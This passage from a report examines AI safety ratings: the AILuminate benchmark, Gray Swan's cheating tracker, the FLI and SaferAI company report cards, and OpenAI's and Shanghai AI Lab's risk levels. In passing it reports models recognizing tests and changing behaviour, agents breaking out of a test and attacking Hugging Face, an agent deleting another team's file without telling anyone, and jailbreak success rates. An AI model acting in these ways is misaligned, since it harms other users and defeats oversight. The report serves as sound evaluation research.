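Eticas audits one system at a time, with tests its auditors choose for that system. A benchmark puts the same questions to every system, which makes the results easier to compare. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, grades each system Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a group measuring the speed of AI systems, launched AILuminate in December 2024 with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the working group behind the benchmark, so companies whose products get grades also had a say in the test.

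### From 12,000 prompts to a percentage

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the method. The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard in three groups.

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
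| Contextual (harmful only in some settings) | Sexual content, specialized advice on elections, money, health or law |

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each category. The prompts simulate naive users, who ask outright for something harmful, and users who know a little about AI safety and offer a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They do not simulate expert attackers.

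Because people can't read every answer, a group of language models marks each answer as violating or not violating the rules. MLCommons trained some of these evaluators on answers that three people had labeled by majority vote. The system's score is the percentage of its answers that the evaluators mark as violating.

### Grading against a reference

Only Excellent has a fixed threshold. For the other grades, MLCommons divides the system's score by a reference score. To set the reference, it takes the two best-scoring open-weight models (models anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column shows the resulting bands if the reference gives violating answers 2 percent of the time.

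| Grade | Rule | Violating answers with a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

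A system's grade can therefore change when the system doesn't. A chatbot with a rate of 1.2 percent is Good against this reference. If better small models lower the reference to 0.7 percent, the same chatbot has 1.7 times the reference rate and becomes Fair. Because the reference moves, MLCommons doesn't need to rescale its grades periodically, as the EU does with energy labels, but readers have to know when MLCommons awarded a grade. The scale would still need revision eventually, because at a reference rate of 0.2 percent, any rate low enough for Very Good would already be Excellent.

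A grade of "Good" means that a chatbot's safety is typical of the field. If the best two small models gave violating answers 10 and 20 percent of the time, the reference rate would be 20 percent, and a chatbot with that rate would be graded "Good". MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grade means a chatbot poses no more risk than the reference, "not that it is risk free". But few people who see "Good" on a product will read that explanation.

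The evaluators' mistakes also affect the grades. MLCommons tuned the evaluators to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less because the reference's score has the same bias. But false alarms still make systems look more alike. Suppose the evaluators miss 10 percent of violations and flag 2 percent of harmless answers. A system with a true violation rate of 1 percent would then measure about 2.9 percent, and one with twice that rate would measure about 3.8 percent.

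| | True rate | Measured rate | Grade from true rates | Grade from measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | 3.8% | | |
| Safer chatbot | 0.8% | 2.7% | Very Good | Good |
| Less safe chatbot | 7.0% | 8.2% | Poor | Fair |

Both chatbots move toward the middle of the scale. With this false-alarm rate, even a perfect chatbot would have a measured rate of 2 percent and could never be graded Excellent. These error rates are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the real margin of error can span more than one grade.

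### Counting every violation once

The overall grade pools all the answers, so every violation counts the same. If a chatbot gave 120 violating answers, all helping with chemical or biological weapons, it would fail 12 percent of the weapons prompts but only 1 percent of the whole test. With a 2 percent reference, its overall grade would be Very Good. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and readers who checked those grades would probably see the problem.

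Hazard grades don't distinguish mild from grave violations within a category. The grade for nonviolent crimes, for example, covers both vandalism and labor trafficking. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that later versions of the benchmark could score severity on a gradient. For specialized advice, the evaluators check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A correct answer about when the polls close is a violation if it has neither a disclaimer nor a link to an official source, while dangerous medical advice can pass if the chatbot also suggests consulting a doctor.

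Each hazard also has its own reference rate, so the same grade can stand for different levels of risk. If the reference rate were 0.5 percent for child sexual exploitation and 5 percent for specialized advice, a chatbot that failed 2 percent of the prompts in each would get Poor on the first and Very Good on the second. Grading this way makes sense for comparing chatbots, but a parent who wants to know how often a chatbot fails would need the percentages.

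AILuminate would grade a chatbot Excellent if it refused every request, even though such a chatbot would be useless. The benchmark company Artificial Analysis accounts for this problem in its own safety index, launched in December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. AILuminate addresses the problem only with a rule against tuning a system to refuse whole topics.

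Every AILuminate prompt is also a single question with a single answer, so the benchmark can't detect a chatbot that resists at first and gives in after an hour, or one that gradually encourages a user's delusions. It doesn't test agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. MLCommons is developing a separate standard for those.

### The results so far

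At launch, MLCommons tested 15 systems in English. Four were graded Very Good: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemma 2 9B from Google, and Phi 3.5 MoE from Microsoft. None was graded Excellent, because MLCommons had deliberately set that threshold beyond what any system could then achieve. Gemma 2 9B is a small open model, so a company that chose by grade alone would have had no reason to pay for a larger one.

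In later results, MLCommons graded Gemma only Good. The model may have given more violating answers, or the reference may have been stricter, and readers can't tell which from the grade alone. MLCommons also named three systems it left out of these results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked not to appear: Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent, and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Naming them is a good practice that voluntary labeling programs could copy, because shoppers otherwise tend to assume that an ungraded product is average.

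MLCommons has tested 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that several of the most advanced models were rated Very Good or Good in ordinary use. But when testers used jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, every model they tested did worse. The jailbreak test is still a draft, and MLCommons removes the models' names from its results, so buyers can't see which models resisted jailbreaks best.

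The drop under attack can be large. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the firm PRISM Eval used software that revised its prompts to suit the model it was attacking. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. A grade from fixed prompts is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to someone that persistent.

### Keeping developers from studying the test

MLCommons made 24,000 English prompts and divided them at random into two equal sets. It keeps the official set secret. Developers can get the practice set on request, a tenth of which is public, and use it to find and fix weaknesses before the official test.

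Keeping the official prompts secret stops developers from memorizing them, but the practice prompts come from the same three suppliers and cover the same hazards in the same style. A developer who trains on the practice prompts may produce a chatbot that handles AILuminate's kind of question well without handling other dangerous questions any better than before. Scores on both sets would rise, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. To detect it, MLCommons would need fresh prompts from a different supplier. It does hold some prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official test to look for signs of memorization.

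MLCommons also keeps the exact evaluators secret. A developer who had them could use them to check every answer before showing it to the user, and replace any they flagged. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even if it weren't perfectly safe. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how good the evaluators are.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to measure how much such precautions help. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and scored 26 benchmarks on their defenses. For example, if developers can run a test as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a system until it passes. The researchers gave this problem a severity of 0.8 out of 1 and estimated that limiting access, as AILuminate does, makes it 70 percent less likely, which leaves a risk of 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). These numbers are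 expert guesses, and several of the researchers had worked on AILuminate. Even so, they found significant risks in all 26 benchmarks.

MLCommons requires a company that advertises an AILuminate grade to state the version of the benchmark and declare results from retired versions "obsolete". The product must have the same weights, safety features and system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) as the system MLCommons tested. If any of these change, the company must present the product as untested. MLCommons can publicly correct a company that breaks these rules, restrict its use of the trademark or ban it permanently. However, it relies partly on companies' own declarations to detect violations.

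The rule on changes is strict, and it specifies how much a system can change before its grade lapses, which most AI audits don't. It also means the grades cover few of the products people use. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on a model graded Very Good will almost certainly write its own system prompt, so its chatbot counts as untested.

None of these measures helps if a model can recognize a test by its style. Models sometimes remark during an evaluation that it looks like one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about a report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that some models can tell evaluations from real use and change their behavior. AILuminate's prompts are artificial and often blunt, so a capable model could probably recognize many of them as tests without having seen them before.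 Its grade would then describe how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

### The economics of a score that can be manipulated

Economists usually assume that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it, so rare inspections with a large penalty can be enough. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyzes AI agents that can also hide their violations. It finds that stronger audits lead agents that still break the rules to hide it better. Rare audits can deter every agent if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and no agent can learn in advance what the auditor will examine. If agents can erase the evidence, the auditor has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder.

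Gans and Holden apply this to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many already had the answers they needed. They continued in order to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained those answers, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

Their model is about agents, but its conditions also help in thinking about developers whose chatbots take a benchmark. AILuminate's secret prompts make it hard for developers to learn the test questions in advance. However, a score gives little evidence of how a developer achieved it, since a chatbot that has learned the style of the test can score the same as a safer one. It is therefore important to limit what developers can gain by gaming the test, but grades increase that gain near a threshold.

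With a reference rate of 2 percent, a chatbot with 372 violations in 12,000 answers has a rate of 3.1 percent and is graded Fair. If its developer eliminates 13 of them, by whatever means, the grade rises to Good. A chatbot with 600 violations would have to eliminate 241 to earn the same grade. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors were most lenient just below an A, and AI developers have a similar reason to concentrate their efforts on chatbots just short of the next grade. If MLCommons advertised the rate instead of the grade, eliminating 13 violations would only improve the first chatbot's result from 3.1 to 3.0 percent.

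### Rates in place of letters

The AI security company Gray Swan published rates without grades when it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how models perform on 17 benchmarks, including how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, as MLCommons does.

One of these benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios, runs each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheats.

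Applying AILuminate's relative bands to these rates can show what a letter grade would hide. The reference here is the 4.1 percent rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, an arbitrary choice.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Multiple of the reference | Hypothetical grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.2 | Very Good |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 1.0 | Good |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 2.0 | Fair |
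| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 4.5 | Poor |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 15.3 | Poor |

The last two models would get the same grade, although one cheats more than three times as often as the other. The rates let a buyer see the difference and decide how much cheating is too much for the job. Rates also stay comparable over time if the test stays the same, whatever happens to other models.

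But a rate can look more exact than it is. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which would range from Very Good to Fair on the hypothetical scale. With an interval this wide, Opus may not differ much from Gemini 4 Neon. A letter would hide this uncertainty too, but people may trust a figure with a decimal point more.

A rate is an average, so it can hide a severe weakness. An agent that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as one that cheated 4 percent of the time in all of them. A company whose work resembled that one scenario should avoid the first agent. Gray Swan helps by publishing results for each type of environment, but a harmless shortcut counts the same in the headline rate as deleting another team's file.

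Gray Swan's separate benchmarks also show that no model is best at everything. Google's newest models cheat more than the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason not to upset them.

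Without a letter grade, readers aren't told whether a result is acceptable. Someone who sees only "4.1 percent" may not know whether that is typical, just as diners in California didn't know that a hygiene score of 75 was near the bottom. Readers may also mistake the rate for a forecast. A chatbot that fails 2 percent of AILuminate's prompts will fail in fewer than one in 50 ordinary conversations, because most people don't ask for dangerous help. An agent's cheating rate at a particular company will depend on how many opportunities to cheat its tasks offer.

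A single line could prevent the first misunderstanding: "Cheated in 4.1% of test runs (likely range 1.2% to 7.8%; other models 0.8% to 62.8%)." It takes up little more room than a grade and shows buyers how the model compares with others and how uncertain that comparison is.

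## Report cards for AI companies

A chatbot can do well on AILuminate even if its developer has no plan for controlling the more dangerous models it wants to build next. Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, therefore grade the companies rather than their chatbots. Both found that even the best companies fall well short of the nonprofits' standards.

### Seven reviewers and nine companies

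The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially those from AI. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks
- existential safety, meaning readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
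- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within each domain as they liked.

The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus or minus changes the number by 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The overall grade is the highest letter whose value the score reaches, so a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7.

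The winter scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | B− |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
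| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | D− |

The index relies on public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so it is not an audit. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It could not examine how well companies protect their model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose this. In the January proposal for AI audits, the auditor gets some internal documents even at the lowest assurance level.

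The grades also cover evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so they do not reflect the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

### A B+ and a D+ in the same average

Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The six domains count equally, so a company with an A in five of them and an F for existential safety would average 3.33, a B+. That grade would badly mislead someone worried about losing control of advanced AI.

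The published figures allow a rough test of other ways to combine the domain scores. If existential safety counted twice, a company's new score would be the sum of six times its current score and its existential safety score, divided by seven. The institute publishes domain results only as letters, and a D+ could be anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so the new scores are ranges.

| Company | Published average | Existential safety counted twice | Worst domain |
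|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.47 to 2.52) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C (2.14 to 2.20) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− (1.87 to 1.91) | D |

Doubling the weight lowers the scores of the top three companies but changes only Google DeepMind's letter grade, so the ranking of the three is fairly robust. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie and the other six companies would fail.

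That rule wouldn't suit this index. Every company's existential safety grade was its lowest or tied for its lowest, so the overall grade would just repeat it. Printing the existential safety grade next to the average would be better, much as King County keeps a separate category for its worst restaurants.

The average can also hide changes over time. Anthropic's overall score barely moved between the two editions, but its grades rose in four domains and fell in the other two. Its grade for safety frameworks, for example, rose from a C+ to a B−.

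In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Only five of the nine companies have published a framework, and the reviewers still considered Anthropic's the most detailed, so a B− may be fair for the document as a whole. But someone who followed only the grades would think Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

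### Two grades for OpenAI

The institute's scorecard lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but the text introducing the results lists it as a C+. The C is correct, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and the institute's own scale requires 2.3 for a C+.

The scorecard also marks OpenAI's C as a decline from the winter edition, although the company's score fell by only 0.03. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but its letter grade stayed the same.

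A few small disagreements among reviewers could produce a change like OpenAI's. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain. If one raised OpenAI from a C to a C+ in one domain, the domain score would rise by 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.06 ÷ 6 = 0.01. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

Two reviewers left the panel between the editions and one joined. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore not evidence that its practices got worse.

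The same problem affects other companies, since the top four are all within 0.04 of a grade boundary. The three failing companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three continents, which the institute emphasizes as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. But with 0.05 more, xAI would have gotten a D−, and no American company would have failed. The larger changes in score are more informative. DeepSeek's fell by more than half and xAI's by nearly half, which is hard to explain by one or two stricter reviewers.

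### SaferAI's 780 judgments

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, grades only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's ratings of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Each criterion received a score from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (fulfilled to the highest standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance.

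The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 51 percent. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

SaferAI's main advantage is that it publishes a score, quotations from the company's framework, its reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. One criterion is whether outsiders audit the company. G42 got 90 percent because it commits to annual external audits of its compliance and to seeking expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic got 75 percent for reviews about once a year, although it limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A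 critic who thinks such a limited review deserves only 25 percent can change the score and recalculate the total.

| What a critic can check | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published, with survey answers | Published, with quotations |
| Individual scores | Confidential | Published for every criterion |
| Reasons for each score | Selected comments from reviewers | Published for every criterion |
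| Weights | Each reviewer's own within a domain, then equal | Fixed and published |
| Whether the company does what it says | Only partly, through incidents, tests and news reports | No |

Individual grades in the index are confidential, so readers can't see how much its reviewers disagreed. An average of 2.0 could come from four Cs or from two Bs and two Ds. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they work with or might want to work for. The institute could preserve it and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, along with the numerical domain scores, which it printed in the first edition.

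Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings depends on how the dimensions are weighted. If risk analysis counted double, OpenAI would lead by 32.2 to 31.6 percent. OpenAI's lowest score on any dimension is also higher, at 28 percent against Anthropic's 21.

The paper contains two different sets of governance scores. Its main table gives OpenAI 35 percent, but a later passage gives it 39 percent, which would be enough to tie with Anthropic overall. Readers can notice such a discrepancy only because SaferAI publishes the component scores as well as the total.

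SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which then ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check all 65 of G42's scores for signs of favoritism.

The two organizations disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, 21 percent to 20 percent, because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments and describes threats in more detail. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall, partly because of Google DeepMind's safety research. On safety frameworks alone, the institute gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, so most of the disagreement comes from what each organization chose to measure.

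### How the press read the grades

Many news reports in July 2026 focused on the industry's failings. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's first place but led with the industry's poor performance. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) led with the broken promises, which the overall grades do not show. It called the index a "third-party review", which listeners could easily take to mean an audit. By contrast, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

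Journalists also used the grades for each domain. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) focused on the Ds and Fs for existential safety in the winter edition. A single grade for each company would not have revealed that weakness. The Independent led with the finding that most AI companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks.

Other coverage treated the grades as a contest. Voronoi titled its infographic about an earlier edition *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report*. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, began by calling Anthropic the "safest AI company in the world" according to independent experts, though the experts had only given it the highest of nine mediocre grades. The article used the phrase ironically, to introduce questions about whether the US military had used Anthropic's model in a strike on an Iranian school.

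This is a milder form of false reassurance than San Diego's restaurant grades produced, because a C+ doesn't suggest that a company is excellent. The danger is that readers will take "best of nine" to mean "safe". The institute told its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. In the first edition's instructions, a C for risk assessment means a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D means that the company's assessments are insufficient to gauge the risk. Printing those descriptions beside the letters would make the grades harder to misread.

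### What the companies did

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that its business customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can scrutinize open models. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, since a developer can't control every copy of a model that anyone can download. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so.

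Axios also pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. The ranking is less open to this criticism, because a reviewer who is pessimistic about AI in general will tend to mark every company down.

One indicator records whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. A company can have good reasons to disagree with that statement, so the indicator does not belong in a safety grade.

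Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation showed companies cared. Participation has increased since the first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Only xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, gave substantive answers to that survey, and OpenAI declined to take part. Five of eight companies responded in late 2025 and five of nine in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

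A company can answer a survey without making its AI safer, but the Future of Life Institute's winter edition listed Anthropic's completed survey as progress. When Tegmark gave Kulp an example of improvement, he cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy.

The institute's recommendations are a better test. In December 2025 it advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did. It also advised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make the danger thresholds in their frameworks measurable, but had to repeat that advice to all three in July 2026. By then, all four companies had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

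Companies have published more safety frameworks since the first edition, but nobody can tell how much the grades contributed, because companies had already promised in Seoul to publish them and new laws in California and the EU also encouraged it. There is currently no good evidence that the grades have changed anything beyond what companies disclose. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how often companies adopt practices the index grades with how often they adopt similar practices it doesn't grade.

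### Do the cards reward disclosure?

Critics can object that a company report card rewards good documents more than safe conduct. A careless company with a well-written framework may get a better grade than a careful one that publishes little.

SaferAI's ratings are particularly open to this objection. A company with the median score could nearly triple it by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks, without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues found that 24 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. They suggest that such companies may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. Their method also gives credit for a clearly described danger threshold, even if it is set too high to be useful.

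The graders acknowledge that they may underrate companies with good but undocumented practices and overrate those that break their promises. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, despite having committed to share such results. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so one that leaves out an important safeguard is inadequate for that purpose even if the company has the safeguard.

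Rating AI companies' safety frameworks is defensible, but that does not justify treating the scores as measures of safety. The scores are most useful for tracking promises. When xAI revised its draft framework in August 2025, it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and SaferAI lowered the relevant scores. An auditor with access to xAI could have found out whether the testing itself had also stopped.

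The AI Safety Index depends less on promises. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor safety, but says it chose indicators on which it could still identify meaningful differences. Some of these indicators concern results, such as safety benchmarks and reported incidents. The index's reviewers also looked beyond the documents when they could. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism. They gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors.

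The top of the ranking would also keep its order without the information-sharing domain. Anthropic would score about 2.5, OpenAI between 2.1 and 2.2, and Google DeepMind between 1.8 and 1.9. Only Google DeepMind's letter grade would change, to a C−.

Disclosure still affects the other domains, because reviewers can't give credit for tests they don't know about. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate on governance, while others credited the companies because nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. A company that gets little press coverage can therefore look better or worse depending on the reviewer. Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although several of its competitors also sought defense contracts.

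The institute has also deliberately rewarded disclosure. In 2024, to encourage companies to engage with its survey, it lowered the transparency grade of any that didn't by one step. That year xAI got a C for transparency and Anthropic a D+, even though xAI had published no substantive tests of its model before release. The penalty of about 0.3 points could explain at most about half of the gap. Reviewers had also praised xAI for supporting a California safety bill.

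The penalty lowered the overall score by about 0.05 points, more than the drop that took OpenAI below a C+ in 2026. It was a reasonable way to get information out of reluctant companies, but showing participation separately, as the scorecard now also does, would have been clearer.

Companies' promises may become more meaningful now that some are enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, while SaferAI gives higher ratings to specific ones. If California enforces the law, companies will find it harder to earn a high score with promises they don't intend to keep.

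## Colors and levels for catastrophic AI risks

The safety frameworks that SaferAI rates contain rating scales of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 9 of 12 companies' policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability in areas such as biology or hacking at which a company must strengthen its protections. A developer can then summarize months of testing in one word, such as "high" or "critical". The NRC's colors also describe rare disasters, but most of the colors stand for a range of probabilities that analysts estimate from decades of equipment records, and no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes.

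### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI published its scale in December 2023, in a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The company promised a scorecard for its advanced models with four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model would be rated low, medium, high or critical in every category, once before OpenAI added safeguards and once after. A model's overall rating would be the rating in its worst category.

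| Worst rating after safeguards | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Release the model |
| High | Continue developing the model but not release it |
| Critical | Neither release the model nor develop it further |

OpenAI assigned the ratings itself. Its Preparedness team tested the models, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, and the company's leaders made the decision, which the board could overturn. The levels described what a model could help someone do. They included no estimate of how many people would try or how often they would succeed, so a "medium" rating did not correspond to a probability of harm.

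In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall because of persuasion. The model's written arguments were no more persuasive than people's on average, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put it just over the threshold for medium. The next month OpenAI also rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium, partly because, as METR notes, they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. That finding is much more worrying than the one about GPT-4o, but someone who saw only the overall rating would have missed it.

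### Two levels in place of four

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", saying they played no part in how it carried out its safety work. It also removed persuasion from the list. The new version tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

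"High" therefore changed its meaning. On the old scorecard, OpenAI could not release a model that was still high after safeguards. In the new version, "High" describes what a model can do regardless of its safeguards, and OpenAI can release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Someone who remembered the old scale could mistake an ordinary release for a broken promise. A model just short of High no longer gets a level, so the public has less warning before a model reaches High.

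Companies also use the same words to mean different things. OpenAI's High level for biology covers a model that gives meaningful help with a known threat to anyone with a basic technical background. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as AI becomes more common. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical, and its critical level includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The same model could plausibly be High at OpenAI and critical at Microsoft.

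Regulators have left these definitions to the companies. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds, which may have several tiers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. That rule prevents saturation, much as leaving the top class almost empty did for the EU's energy label. However, a company still decides where to put the next tier.

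### Three zones from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, rates models from many developers. In the first version of its risk report, from July 2025, it set two lines for each danger: a red line at the level it considered intolerable, and a yellow line below that as an early warning. It assessed each danger by considering where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it, and what abilities that would take.

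| Zone | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

No model was in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion.

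For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were yellow. The scheme has no color for this uncertainty, so green would suggest that they had ruled out the danger and yellow would suggest that they had found it.

Like OpenAI's levels, the colors aren't based on a probability of catastrophe. The laboratory is more independent than a developer rating its own product, but it can't make OpenAI or Alibaba act on a yellow rating, so the responses are only recommendations.

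In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, with tests of 13 models from ten developers. Their abstract and introduction describe results for each danger without placing any model in a zone. They write that recent reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier ones, but someone reading only those sections can't tell whether any model is close to the red line. The update covers five of the original seven dangers and omits biological and chemical risks, for which the color had been most in doubt.

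### When a smaller risk gets the worse color

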